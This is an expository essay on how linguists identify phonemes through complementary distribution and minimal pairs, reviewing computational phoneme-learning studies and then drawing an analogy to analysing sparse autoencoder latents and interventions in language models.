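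Speakers' judgements hide some of the work of separating overlapping sounds. When a linguist tests a contrast, the speaker hears a whole word, not one with a piece of sound spliced in. The new consonant overlaps with its neighbours as usual, and the speaker has to separate them before deciding whether the word has changed.

In *Speech Sounds and Sequences*, from the early 1960s, Halle argued that no general procedure can cut speech into phonemes. The vocal tract takes time to move, so in fast speech it may only approximate a position or miss it. He proposed a device that could recover phonemes without cutting. It would take a possible sequence of phonemes, use the rules of pronunciation to compute how that sequence should sound, and compare the result with the signal. Trying every sequence would take too long, so a rough first analysis would exclude most of them. If two sequences fitted equally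 well, as *balm* and *bomb* do in many American dialects, the device would print both, an ambiguity that Bloch's school did not allow.

Halle's device shows that discrete units don't have to occupy separate stretches of sound. But it needs a list of phonemes and their pronunciations in advance, which is what a linguist studying an unfamiliar language is trying to find. Fowler and colleagues noticed a similar advantage in computer models of how infants learn sound categories. All the models they knew of began with empty categories for segments, whereas an infant must first discover that segments exist. A program that clusters raw speech has no transcription to start from, so it has to find the segments as well as group them into phonemes.

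### Do segments exist outside the transcription?

A segment is a unit the size of a single consonant or vowel. If trained listeners do so much of the separating, the segments they write down might not be in the speech. Fowler and colleagues distinguish three positions: segments exist only in speakers' knowledge, in both knowledge and speech, or in neither.

"Perception of the Speech Code" (1967) agrees with the American linguist Charles Hockett that speakers start with discrete segments, which coarticulation then merges. Hockett compared the process to a wringer crushing a row of coloured Easter eggs. The best evidence that speakers know segments comes from slips of the tongue. Someone who says *kotcher kishen* for *kosher kitchen* has exchanged two consonants. Speakers also exchange whole words, but rarely syllables. Clear exchanges of single distinctive features, such as *glear plue sky*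 for *clear blue sky*, are rare too. Laboratory recordings are less tidy than these written examples. They contain many errors that are partial, inaudible, or in movements smaller than a phoneme.

Fowler and colleagues ask how children could learn about segments if speech contained no trace of them, unless the idea were innate. Children might work out the segments by comparing whole words, so this objection isn't decisive. Redford (2023), in *Acoustic Theories of Speech Perception*, describes theories in which people store traces of whole words, from which smaller units emerge.

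Port and the linguist Alice Faber reject segments both in speech and in speakers' knowledge of language. Faber's argument draws on phonology. In Hungarian, the vowels of a word stem agree in being front or back, and some phonologists describe this as a single distinctive feature value that extends over several vowels. Described this way, a word looks less like a row of separate feature bundles.

Port's argument is mainly about memory. *How are words stored in memory* (Port, 2007) describes an experiment in which people listened to a long list of recorded words and judged whether each was new or repeated. They did 8% better when a repeated word was in the same voice, and the advantage was the same whether the list contained two voices or twenty. Port infers that people automatically store words in rich auditory detail, including the speaker's voice, rather than in a compact code of phonemes.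 *Forget about phonemes* (Port, 2010) treats phonemes as a community's conventions, which are only approximately discrete. Port argues that literate people mistake them for units in the mind because they have spent years using an alphabet.

Fowler and colleagues reply that people can remember both a voice and the consonants it produced. In the same experiment, listeners were still right about 80% of the time when the voice changed. A Dutch experiment is harder to explain without segments. Norris, McQueen and Cutler played words in which a sound halfway between [f] and [s] replaced the final [f]. Listeners learned to hear more such sounds as [f], and a later study found that the learning carried over to words not heard in training. Port accepts that people can compute generalisations from stored examples when they need them. But here they would have to compute which consonant the words share,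 and that is hard to distinguish in practice from using a segment.

The evidence on literacy is mixed. People who can't read usually do badly at counting or deleting phonemes, but in one study that Fowler and colleagues review, nine of 51 preschool non-readers divided words into phonemes perfectly. When illiterate villagers in Portugal repeated invented words, their errors followed the same patterns as those of literate villagers and included single-consonant changes such as *eflara* for *eplara*. But [p] and [f] are fairly similar, so this slip might involve only some of the consonant's properties.

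Researchers disagree about which position is the usual one. Fowler and colleagues think most of their field places segments only in knowledge. In *Phonemes*, Kazanina, Bowers and Idsardi (2017) defend phonemes as units of perception and call that view the minority one.

Fowler and colleagues argue that segments exist in speech, and that others missed them by looking for separate slices of sound. They identify segments with gestures, movements that narrow or close the vocal tract at some point and then open it again. The gestures for a consonant and a vowel overlap in time, but each remains a separate action. For example, /di/ and /du/ share the same tongue-tip gesture for /d/ and differ only in the vowel gesture that accompanies it.

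Speakers adjust their movements to complete a disrupted gesture. In a 1984 experiment, a device unexpectedly pulled the speaker's jaw down during the final consonant of /bæb/. Within about 20 to 30 milliseconds, the upper lip began to move further down to compensate. It didn't for the /z/ of /bæz/, which doesn't require the lips to close. Listeners also seem to separate overlapping gestures. Fowler found in 1981 that people heard acoustically identical weak vowels as different when the surrounding vowels differed, and acoustically different ones as alike when the surrounding vowels accounted for the difference.

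Critics attribute such results to auditory contrast. Just as lukewarm water feels cool after hot water, a vowel with middling formants may sound low between vowels with high ones. Fowler and colleagues counter with experiments in which listeners adjusted for a preceding consonant that they could identify only by watching the speaker. A contrast between sounds can't explain that adjustment, although Kingston and colleagues argued for the contrast account again in 2014.

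The claim that gestures combine into segments has less support. The consonant /p/ needs two gestures, one to close the lips and one to open the vocal folds. When researchers used a small paddle to delay the lip closure, the vocal folds also opened late, but the following vowel was not delayed. This suggests that the two gestures belong together, but Fowler and colleagues admit that such evidence is sparse and indecisive. Catherine Browman and Louis Goldstein, who developed the theory of gestures, don't accept this claim. It also covers only careful speech. A speaker can answer a question with a continuous vowel-like murmur that has the melody of *I don't know* but no segments.

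The results of the two tests depend on the units the linguist starts with, so the tests can't settle this dispute. *Pat* differs from *bat* by one gesture, which makes the [p] voiceless, and *mat* differs from *bat* by another, which lowers the soft palate and lets air through the nose. A linguist who starts with segments finds the phonemes /p/, /b/ and /m/, while one who starts with gestures finds a lip closure and two other gestures that can accompany it.

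### What do the tests need from a signal?

An analyst needs candidate units to apply the two tests to any signal. These units can overlap in time, as gestures do, but the analyst must be able to recognize when a unit recurs and to replace it with a different one.

The analyst also needs environments that recur and can be defined separately from the unit. Coarticulation makes this difficult because each sound leaves traces in its neighbours. If a linguist described the neighbours in full acoustic detail, no two occurrences would have the same environment. There would then be no minimal pairs, and any two units would be in complementary distribution. A description that is too coarse causes the opposite problem, as when a linguist overlooks the boundary in *Kuhchen* and counts two allophones as separate phonemes.

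Finally, the tests need a way to judge whether exchanging two units creates a contrast, regardless of how similar the units are. The two chirps of /d/ sound very different but signal the same consonant, while the puff of air that English speakers ignore changes one word into another in Hindi. Linguists get this judgement from a speaker of the language. For a neural network, it would have to come from the network's output.

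## Can a program find phonemes with the two tests?

Programs can now carry out much of the mechanical procedure that Bloch and his colleagues wanted. They compare environments faster and more consistently than a linguist, but they can't ask a speaker whether a change in sound makes a different word. Most researchers who write these programs want to know how infants learn phonemes. Infants have a similar limitation, since they understand few words at 10 to 12 months, when they begin to have trouble hearing differences between allophones.

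### A measure of complementary distribution

In a large transcript, a single slip by the speaker or the transcriber can spoil a perfect complementary distribution. A program therefore needs to measure how close two phones come to it. Peperkamp, Le Calvez and colleagues (2006) proposed a way to do this in *The acquisition of allophonic rules*. Their program starts from transcribed speech and counts which phone follows each phone. From the counts it estimates a probability:

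P(c | s) = (n(c, s) + 1) / (n(s) + N)

Here s is a phone and c is an environment, in this case the next phone. The number of times s occurs in c is n(c, s), the number of times s occurs at all is n(s), and N is the number of different environments. P(c | s) is the estimated probability that an occurrence of s is in environment c. Adding 1 above the line and N below it has the same effect as adding one imaginary occurrence of s in every environment. Without these, an environment in which a phone never occurred would have probability zero, and the next formula would divide by zero:

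D(s₁, s₂) = Σ [ P(c | s₁) log (P(c | s₁) / P(c | s₂)) + P(c | s₂) log (P(c | s₂) / P(c | s₁)) ], where the sum runs over all environments c

This is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. It is zero when two phones have the same distribution and grows as their environments overlap less.

Suppose there are only two environments, and two phones occur 98 times each, one only in the first environment and the other only in the second. Each phone then has probability 99/100, or 0.99, in its own environment and 0.01 in the other. Each environment contributes 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5, so the divergence is about 9.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Rare phones get low scores even if they never share an environment. If each phone had occurred only once, the probabilities would be ⅔ and ⅓, and the divergence would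 be only about 0.46 nats.

The program computes the divergence for every pair of phones and converts it to a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average. It classifies pairs with Z-scores above a chosen threshold as allophones of one phoneme. In each of these pairs, it labels the phone with the more unusual distribution as the special variant and the other as the default.

Peperkamp and colleagues first tried this on an invented language with 46 equally common phonemes in random order. One phoneme had a second allophone, which replaced the usual one in eight environments. Given at least 400 utterances, the program ranked these two allophones above every other pair. With 5,000 utterances, it still did so when the researchers replaced 40% of the phones at random, or when the allophone rule applied only 20% of the time.

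### Why French was harder

The next test used about 42,000 short utterances of French speech to children. The researchers took the phonemes from a pronouncing dictionary and added allophones by applying two rules of French. One makes /k/ and /g/ palatal before front vowels and semivowels, and the other makes seven consonants, including /r/ and /l/, voiceless before a voiceless consonant. The 35 phonemes became 44 phones, which form 946 pairs, nine of them pairs of allophones.

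With the threshold at one standard deviation above the average, the program found seven of the nine pairs. The two it missed involved the rarest phonemes in the corpus. It also picked out 129 pairs that don't belong together, so about 95% of the pairs it found were wrong. The added allophones don't explain these errors, because the rate of false alarms was nearly as high without them.

The false alarms probably arise because phones are not equally common in all positions in a syllable or word. In French, the semivowel [ɥ] of *pluie*, "rain", occurs only before vowels, and the vowel [œ] of *peur*, "fear", occurs only before consonants, but no phonologist would put them in one phoneme. English [h] and [ŋ] pose the same problem, and the French corpus contained dozens of such pairs. The invented language had no such restrictions, which explains why the program did so well on it.

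Linguists exclude these pairs by requiring phonetic similarity, and Peperkamp and colleagues turned that requirement into two filters. They described each phone by its place of articulation, voicing, nasality, lip rounding and sonority, a scale that runs from voiceless stops to low vowels. The first filter rejects a pair if some third phone lies between its members on all five properties. The second rejects a pair if the supposed allophone resembles the phones beside it less than the default phone does. The second filter works because most allophonic rules make a sound more like its neighbours, as when /r/ loses its voicing before a voiceless consonant.

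At the same threshold, the first filter alone left 8 false alarms and the second alone left 6. Using both filters removed all the false alarms and kept all seven correct pairs.

However, the filters rely on a good deal of phonological knowledge. Somebody has to describe how speakers articulate every phone before the program can start, and the program would miss any allophones that are not neighbours in that description. The researchers had also added the allophones to the transcript using the same kind of rules that the second filter favours.

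### Too many allophones

In *Learning Phonemes With a Proto-Lexicon*, Martin, Peperkamp and Dupoux (2013) note that coarticulation gives real speech far more than nine variants, and that speech recognition systems for many speakers typically distinguish 2,000 to 12,000. They tested whether the divergence measure still works when the number of allophones grows.

Their main corpus was 7.5 million words of spoken Japanese, transcribed with 42 phonemes. They divided each phoneme into artificial allophones according to what follows it. With two allophones per phoneme, for example, /a/ might become [a₁] before some phonemes, chosen at random, and [a₂] before the rest. A phoneme could have up to 43 allophones, one for each following phoneme and one for the end of an utterance.

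To score the measure, they took one random pair of phones from the same phoneme and one random pair from different phonemes. The score is the probability that the same-phoneme pair has the higher divergence. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Average number of phones in the Japanese corpus | Score of the divergence measure |
|---|---|
| 79 | 0.852 |
| 164 | 0.692 |
| 269 | 0.632 |
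| 426 | 0.592 |
| 568 | 0.562 |
| 737 | 0.548 |

The score falls because, in the extreme case where every phone occurs before only one phoneme, almost any two phones in the corpus are in complementary distribution. The [k] before /u/ and the [k] before /e/ are, as allophones should be, but so are the [k] before /u/ and the [m] before /a/. If the 43 environments were equally common, two phones from different phonemes would share an environment only once in 43 times, so complementary distribution would hold for every pair from the same phoneme and for about 98% of pairs from different phonemes.

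Martin and colleagues conclude that looking for complementary distribution is efficient only when a learner has already almost solved the problem. Linguists rarely notice this because their transcriptions merge most of the variants before the test begins.

*Combining Indicators of Allophony* (Boruta, 2011) used English child-directed speech with artificial allophones to compare three formulas for measuring how far two distributions differ. The three performed almost identically, and all fell below chance when phonemes had many allophones.

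### Evidence from word forms

Martin and colleagues then added a second source of evidence. In one of their corpora, the Japanese word *atama*, "head", ends in [a₂] before *ga*, which marks the subject, but in [a₁] before *to*, "and". The program therefore finds two forms that differ only in their last phone. The researchers counted this as evidence that [a₁] and [a₂] belong to the same phoneme.

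A linguist draws the opposite conclusion from a minimal pair, but the linguist knows that *pin* and *bin* have different meanings, while the program has only the forms. Two long forms that differ in one phone could be two words or one word that speakers pronounce in two ways. When phonemes have allophones at the edges of words, the second explanation is usually right, because different long words are seldom identical except for one phone. This inference is less reliable for short words, such as Japanese *kiku*, "listen", and *kiki*, "crisis", and some longer words also differ in only one phone. To limit such mistakes, the program ignored words of fewer than four phones.

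If the program could ask a speaker, the classical definitions would support its answer. The speaker would say that both forms mean "head", so exchanging the phones does not change the word. [a₁] and [a₂] are also in complementary distribution once the environment includes the next word. Because the program cannot ask a speaker, it has to guess which explanation is more common.

In their second experiment, Martin and colleagues kept only pairs of phones that distinguish at least one pair of word forms, and ranked these by divergence. Infants don't know where words begin and end, so another version of the program replaced words with the most frequent 10% of strings of four to eight phones. The researchers also ran both versions on a Dutch corpus of nine million words. Even with the largest number of allophones, the score stayed above 0.7 with word forms and above 0.65 with frequent strings.

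Complementary distribution contributed little to this. In the Japanese version with frequent strings, ranking by divergence scored 0.223 higher than ranking at random with 79 phones, and 0.051 higher with 164. With 269 phones or more, the gain was never more than 0.006.

The word forms had a weakness of their own, which shows in the number of Japanese pairs that passed the filter:

| Average number of phones | Pairs kept from the same phoneme | Pairs kept from different phonemes |
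|---|---|---|
| 79 | 11 | 210 |
| 164 | 109 | 943 |
| 269 | 475 | 2,221 |
| 426 | 1,819 | 3,177 |
| 568 | 3,974 | 2,595 |
| 737 | 7,803 | 0 |

Many mistakes come from grammatical endings. *Aruku* ("walk") and *aruke* (the command "walk!") differ only in their final vowel, so when there are few allophones, the program wrongly keeps the two vowels as a possible pair. When there are many, the [k] before /u/ and the [k] before /e/ are different phones, so the two forms differ in two places and the program no longer compares them.

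The zero in the last row follows from the design of the experiment. In that row, the next phoneme can always be identified from the current phone, so two forms that are identical up to the last phone must end in the same phoneme. Coarticulation in real speech does not identify the next phoneme as reliably.

In a third experiment, the phones on both sides determined the allophone, and the number of phones rose into the thousands. At the largest sizes the researchers could compute, the score was about 0.8 with word forms and about 0.7 with frequent strings. The method still can't find a rule that applies only inside words, because such a rule never gives one word two forms. Its output is also only a list of scored pairs, so a learner would still have to choose a cutoff and group the phones into phonemes.

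Boruta improved the evidence from words by counting how many pairs of forms each pair of phones distinguishes and giving longer forms more weight. Boruta scored each method by the correlation between its answers and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. With nine allophones per phoneme, the weighted count scored 0.563 and the divergence measure 0.017. Multiplying the count by a distributional measure lowered the score to 0.393 at best, so a learner with this many allophones would have done better to ignore complementary distribution.

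### Allophones from real recordings

Random rules imitate coarticulation poorly, because coarticulation gives a phoneme similar variants in similar environments. Fourtassi, Schatz and colleagues (2014) used more realistic allophones in *Exploring the Relative Role of Bottom-up and Top-down Information in Phoneme Learning*. They trained a speech recogniser on about 40 hours each of English and Japanese speech, with the phonemes labelled. The recogniser learned a separate model of each phoneme for each pair of neighbouring sounds. The researchers then merged the models for similar environments until each phoneme had between 2 and 20 allophones on average.

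They compared evidence from word forms with acoustic similarity, which they measured by how close the recogniser's models of two allophones were. The table gives their scores for English, using the word-form measure they introduced.

| Allophones per phoneme | Word forms, random allophones | Word forms, realistic allophones | Acoustic similarity, realistic allophones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.951 | 0.643 | 0.916 |
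| 5 | 0.982 | 0.611 | 0.918 |
| 10 | 0.981 | 0.571 | 0.893 |
| 20 | 0.966 | 0.559 | 0.879 |

With realistic allophones, word forms did little better than guessing. The results for Japanese were similar, with scores of about 0.54 to 0.55 for word forms and 0.83 to 0.91 for acoustic similarity.

Word forms fail here because many allophones never give one word two forms. Suppose that /p/ becomes [p₁] only after one group of sounds and [p₂] only after another. In a word that ends in /p/, the same sound always comes before the /p/, so the word can't end in [p₁] in one sentence and [p₂] in the next. Random rules scatter the environments and usually leave some overlap, but realistic rules often don't. With two allophones per phoneme, 93% of the random English allophone pairs distinguished at least two word forms, compared with 49% of the realistic pairs. With 20 allophones per phoneme, the figures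 were 94% and 14%.

Fourtassi and colleagues call a pair of sounds "invisible" if it never distinguishes two word forms. The original method counted the sounds in every invisible pair as different phonemes, which is correct for [h] and [ŋ] but wrong for the many pairs that are allophones of the same phoneme. When they left out the invisible pairs, the word-form scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.96 in both languages. But with 20 allophones per phoneme, less than 2% of all pairs remained in English and about 5% in Japanese.

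For the remaining pairs, the program would have to rely on similarity. Its high scores in this experiment are encouraging, though the task was easier than an infant's. The researchers derived every allophone from recordings already labelled with phonemes and assumed that the learner knew all the word boundaries.

### Using rough meanings

A program could come closer to the linguist's test if it had even a little information about what words mean. The French word *canard*, "duck", ends in a voiced or a voiceless *r* depending on the next word, while *canal* ends in [l]. All three forms differ only in the last phone. Fourtassi and Dupoux (2014) reasoned in *A Rudimentary Lexicon and Semantics Help Bootstrap Phoneme Acquisition* that the two forms of *canard* should appear in similar conversations, and *canal* in different ones.

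Their program recorded which 20-utterance stretches each form occurred in, and calculated how similar these records were for two forms. In the combined measure, a pair of forms counts as evidence for a single phoneme in proportion to that similarity. The two forms of *canard* are therefore stronger evidence than the pair *canard* and *canal*.

The program had to find the words itself, and it recovered only 15 to 22% of the real English words and 10 to 15% of the Japanese ones. Even so, word forms generally scored above 0.7, rough meaning did better, and combining the two was the most reliable overall. This approach restores part of the classical minimal pair test, but the experiment didn't include invisible pairs, so it doesn't show that meaning could help with them.

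### Learning sounds and words together

The programs described so far receive phones as discrete symbols. In recordings of men, women and children, however, different English vowels can sound alike, so a program that looks only for clusters may find one large cluster where there are two vowels.

*A role for the developing lexicon in phonetic category acquisition* (Feldman, Griffiths and colleagues, 2013) uses words to separate such vowels. If one vowel occurs in *milk* and another in *game*, the rest of the word shows which is which, even when the vowels sound alike. The model sorts vowels into categories and word forms into a vocabulary at the same time, so each task can help with the other. It represents a vowel by two numbers, the frequencies of its first two formants.

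The researchers tested the model on ten invented vocabularies made from 12 English vowels. It found 11.9 vowels on average, while two programs that clustered the vowels without using words found 8 and 5.5. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers generated the vowels from the bell-shaped distributions that all three programs assume.

Feldman and colleagues point out that their model treats minimal pairs "in the opposite way" from linguists. It has no access to meaning, so it tends to treat two similar forms as one word. When they gave it real English words and a strong preference for a small vocabulary, it merged *pin*, *pan* and *pen* and added a broad extra vowel category to cover the different pronunciations. More data would not solve this, because English has more minimal pairs than the model predicts. With a weaker preference for a small vocabulary, the model found the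 correct 12 vowels, though it split some words into several entries.

Infants can also find minimal pairs unhelpful. In an experiment by Thiessen that Feldman and colleagues review, 15-month-olds learned *daw* as the name of an object and failed to notice when the name changed to *taw*. They did notice if they had also learned *dawbow* and *tawgoo* as names for other objects, but learning the minimal pair *dawgoo* and *tawgoo* did not help.

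The model also reverses the test of complementary distribution, since it uses the fact that two sounds consistently occur in different words as evidence that they belong to two categories. This is a serious weakness, because allophones often occur in different words. The invented data contained no coarticulation, and Feldman and colleagues expect that their model would wrongly separate variants of one phoneme in real speech.

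### Finding the phonemes and the rule at once

Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada, has three vowel phonemes, /i/, /u/ and /a/. Speakers lower all three before uvular consonants, which are made with the back of the tongue against the uvula. A phonetician might therefore write six phones, with [e], [o] and [ɑ] before uvulars and [i], [u] and [a] elsewhere. Dillon, Dunbar and Idsardi (2013) studied these vowels in *A Single-Stage Approach to Learning Phonological Categories*, using 239 measured vowels from one speaker and larger samples generated from those measurements.

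They first clustered the vowels by their formants, and in one run the program found six clusters. They then applied Peperkamp and colleagues' divergence measure, counting only whether a uvular followed each vowel. Of the true pairs, [i] and [e] scored 0.810, but [u] and [o] scored 0.138 and [a] and [ɑ] scored 0.104. The false pair [i] and [ɑ] had the highest score, 0.846.

The clustering divided /u/ into a front and a back vowel instead of a higher and a lower one. Neither vowel occurred mainly before uvulars, so the test for complementary distribution could not merge them. The six clusters looked fairly close to the six phones, but small errors in the clustering were enough to make the second stage fail.

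Dillon and colleagues avoid this by learning the phonemes and the rule together. Their model describes the average formants of phoneme k as:

mₖ + u rₖ

Here mₖ is the phoneme's usual position, rₖ is the shift that a uvular causes, and u is 1 before a uvular and 0 elsewhere. Each phoneme thus has two allophones in complementary distribution by definition. The model also requires both allophones to have the same spread around their averages, which acts as a kind of similarity test.

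This model usually found three categories. When it did, it grouped the vowels slightly better than plain clustering with three categories, scoring 0.71 against 0.67 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It needs no vocabulary or minimal pairs. But the researchers specified which vowels came before uvulars, so they had already chosen the environment that a linguist would have to discover.

### Starting from raw speech

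Programs that receive a continuous recording must find the units without this help. In 2008, Varadarajan, Khudanpur and Dupoux clustered 40 hours of conversation. Martin and colleagues report that the resulting units worked well for speech recognition but did not match phonemes one to one. The units were very numerous, and each was closely tied to the sounds around it.

Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* that infants may not learn phoneme-sized units at first either. They trained separate models on English and Japanese, using 9 to 20 hours of speech for each. Their program describes the sound every hundredth of a second with 39 numbers and fits a large set of bell-shaped clusters to these numbers. It then represents a stretch of speech by the probability of each cluster at each moment.

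To test whether a model could tell two sounds apart, the researchers checked whether recordings of the same sound were closer to each other than to recordings of the other sound. For 81.7% of 1,295 contrasts, a model did better if it was trained on the language the contrast came from. Models trained on Japanese were particularly poor at distinguishing the first consonants of English *rock* and *lock*, as Japanese infants are. One hour of training speech was enough to produce this difference.

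However, the clusters did not correspond to phonemes. There were 10 to 20 times as many clusters as phonemes, and each was active for only about a quarter of a phoneme's duration. The models used about two different clusters for the middle of the same phone when one speaker said the same word ten times, and about three when ten different speakers said it. A recogniser trained with phoneme labels gave nearly constant results on the same recordings, so the recordings did not cause this variation.

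A system can therefore distinguish the sounds of a language, and even make the same mistakes as an infant, without having a discrete unit for each sound. The two linguistic tests would also be hard to apply to such clusters, because most clusters would be narrow enough to be in complementary distribution with one another, and a cluster's neighbour would often be another piece of the same phone.

Researchers are still trying to derive phonemes from learned units, and *DiscoPhon* (2026) is a benchmark for this task. Many recent units come from clustering the activations of neural speech models. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) reports that 250 such clusters correspond well to phonemes, and that with more clusters, each phoneme has its own more specific set of clusters. The researchers matched clusters to phonemes using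 labelled speech, which a linguist studying an unfamiliar language would not have.

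## What would the two tests be on neural activations?

To run the two tests on a language model, a researcher would first have to decide what counts as a unit, an environment and a change of word, because an activation has no separate places for a unit and its neighbours. No published study appears to have run both tests together on a language model, or to have worked out what each part of the procedure would correspond to in one. This table is therefore an analogy, although published experiments are relevant to most of its rows.

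| In linguistics | On a network's activations | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Neuron | Easy to list | Often responds to several unrelated things |
| | Direction | Can capture a property spread over many neurons | Infinitely many candidates |
| | Latent of an SAE | A finite list, with a firing strength on every input | Depends on how the SAE was trained |
| Environment | Surrounding text, without the token where the unit occurs | Independent of any SAE | Exact wordings rarely recur |
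| | Other latents active at the same position | Discrete, and can recur under different wordings | Comes from the same SAE as the unit |
| Speaker's judgement that the word has changed | Change in the model's output after an intervention | Works for any exchange | Has no natural cutoff |
| Phonetic similarity | Similarity of decoder directions | Quick to compute | A poor guide to effects on the output |

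For neural activations, a minimal pair is either two inputs that differ in one controlled respect, or one input for which the researcher swaps two latents inside the model. The definition of complementary distribution stays the same, except that it applies to latents instead of phones.

### Neurons, directions or latents?

Researchers use "feature" for several kinds of object. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, items in an SAE's dictionary, and components of circuits (the subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour).

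A researcher can change the neurons of a layer one at a time, as the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) points out. But if a neuron responds to both Korean text and academic citations, changing it changes two things at once, so the result isn't a minimal pair. Changing sets of neurons is no better, because a layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ sets to try, and an interpretable direction may not correspond to any of them.

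The linguist's second step is to list the phones. A researcher can't complete the equivalent list for directions, because tilting a direction by a hundredth of a degree gives another candidate. To find a few useful directions, the researcher has to train something extra, such as a classifier or an SAE, and the training introduces its own errors.

Latents are the most practical substitute for phones. Like a list of phones, a list of latents may contain several variants of one unit, which the two tests would have to group. It may also contain latents that are combinations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that latents often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE.

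An SAE cannot separate two features that always occur together in its training data. In their main proof that SAEs recover features, Peng and colleagues therefore assume that each feature in a pair sometimes occurs without the other. The vowels of *bait* and *bet* pose a similar problem because they differ in three ways at once.

### What is the environment of a latent?

The environment of a phone excludes the phone itself, and the environment of a latent that fires on the word *Monday* should likewise exclude *Monday*. Otherwise the latents for *Monday* and *Tuesday* could never share an environment, just as [p] and [b] could never share one if the whole words *pin* and *bin* counted as environments.

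Leaving out the current token works less well for a latent that responds to a whole passage. A latent for French text fires because of the surrounding words, which are still there, so it will almost never share an environment with a latent for Korean text. The two latents are in complementary distribution for much the same uninteresting reason as English [h] and [ŋ].

Since exact wordings rarely recur, the researcher has to describe the text more coarsely, perhaps by the previous word or the topic. The result also depends on the size of the window. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) counts latents that occur together in the same sentence, paragraph, subchapter or chapter of a textbook. A latent is present in a sentence if it fires strongly enough on any token there, and in a larger unit if it is present in any sentence of that unit. Two latents that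 never occur together in a smaller unit, such as a token or a sentence, can therefore still occur together in a larger one.

A researcher could instead describe the environment by the other latents that fire at the same position, but exchanging one latent might also change the others. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes a way to check for a related problem by constructing activations from one known feature or from two added together, then comparing the latents that fire. If the SAE encodes the features independently, the latents for the pair should be those for the first feature plus those for the second. If some latents disappear or new ones appear, each feature affects how the SAE encodes the other, much as neighbouring sounds affect each other in speech.

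Sometimes a researcher can subtract the effect of the preceding text from the activations. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) collected 16-token excerpts of web text that end in a day of the week, and replaced the day with each of the other six. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, and the preceding text mostly shifts all seven together.

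With the circle scaled to radius 1, neighbouring days were 0.90 apart, and activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 across excerpts. When the researchers subtracted each excerpt's average over the seven days, the scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters. Dillon and colleagues' model of Inuktitut vowels treats context similarly, by adding a shift to a phoneme's usual position.

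### How can a model's output show a contrast?

An editor can't cut the /d/ of /di/ cleanly out of a recording, but exchanging latents is simple arithmetic. The researcher subtracts fⱼ(x) dⱼ, the contribution of latent j, and adds dₖ, the direction of latent k, at the same strength. The rest of the network then runs as usual and, in a language model, produces a new probability for every possible next token.

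A speaker can say that the word is still the same, but an intervention nearly always changes some probabilities slightly, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff or ask a narrower question. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses sentence pairs that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and measures whether the model gives *is* or *are* the higher probability as the next word. It compares interventions on groups of latents after matching either the size of the change to the activation or its effect on the whole output, and the results of the comparison depend on which is matched.

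Even if the output stays the same, the latents may have different functions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* reports that when researchers remove one attention head, a component that moves information between positions, other heads sometimes compensate. An intervention can also produce an activation that no text would produce, and the network's response to it may not show how the network normally behaves.

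Effects can also depend on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same kind of intervention had different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of what was intended. A researcher who finds that an exchange makes no difference in one sentence should therefore try it in others, as a linguist would after finding that *economics* can begin with either of two vowels.

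### Why not judge contrast from firing alone?

Intervening on latents takes more work than recording when they fire, but Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the effects of interventions cannot, in general, be inferred from firing. Suppose that activations have two entries, a₁ and a₂, and that a₂ is zero on every prompt. One network outputs a₁, and another outputs a₁ + 5a₂. The two networks behave identically on all the prompts, so no statistic about firing and output can distinguish them. However, adding 1 to a₂ leaves the first network's output unchanged and raises the second's by 5.

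The general proof works in the same way, by adding to the network's output a term that is zero on all the observed activations but changes in a direction they don't cover. The observations therefore can't determine the size or sign of an intervention's effect if its average change includes such a direction. In Guo and colleagues' evaluation, the typical change lay almost entirely outside the directions covered by the observed activations.

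A researcher with access to the network can avoid the problem by computing its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation. Guo and colleagues tested this on four pairings of a language model with an SAE. When removing a latent had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, while a linear fit to the observed firing was right in only 17–35%. The linear fit probably did worse than chance because it used only the last position of each prompt and so predicted no change for latents that fired only earlier.

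In an example chosen afterwards, the model Gemma-2-9B gave *Turkish* a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that a firing-based method ranked first barely changed that probability. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar mismatch without an SAE. Mentioning an early hour moves the activation for a weekday slightly towards the previous day, and mentioning a late hour moves it towards the next. But the activation's position between two days had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted for a train's departure. When the researchers moved the activation halfway to a neighbouring day, the prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in another direction, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

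Firing and effect may also have to be measured at different positions in the text. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) points out that detecting a word requires the activation after the word has appeared, while changing it requires intervening before the model produces it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes latents that mainly analyse the input from those that mainly affect the output, so a latent that fires on *Monday* does not necessarily make the model write *Monday*.

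### Three measures of similarity

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) define three measures that help distinguish directions, firing and effects. They use these measures to compare latents from two SAEs trained at the same place in a network, but the formulas also work for two latents from one SAE.

Decoder similarity is the inner product of the two directions, each of length one:

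dⱼ · dₖ

Activation similarity, or co-activation, compares the firing strengths:

E[fⱼ fₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²])

E is the average over inputs, counting each token position as one input. Since firing strengths can't be negative, the result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the latents never fire on the same input, and 1 if their strengths are always in the same proportion.

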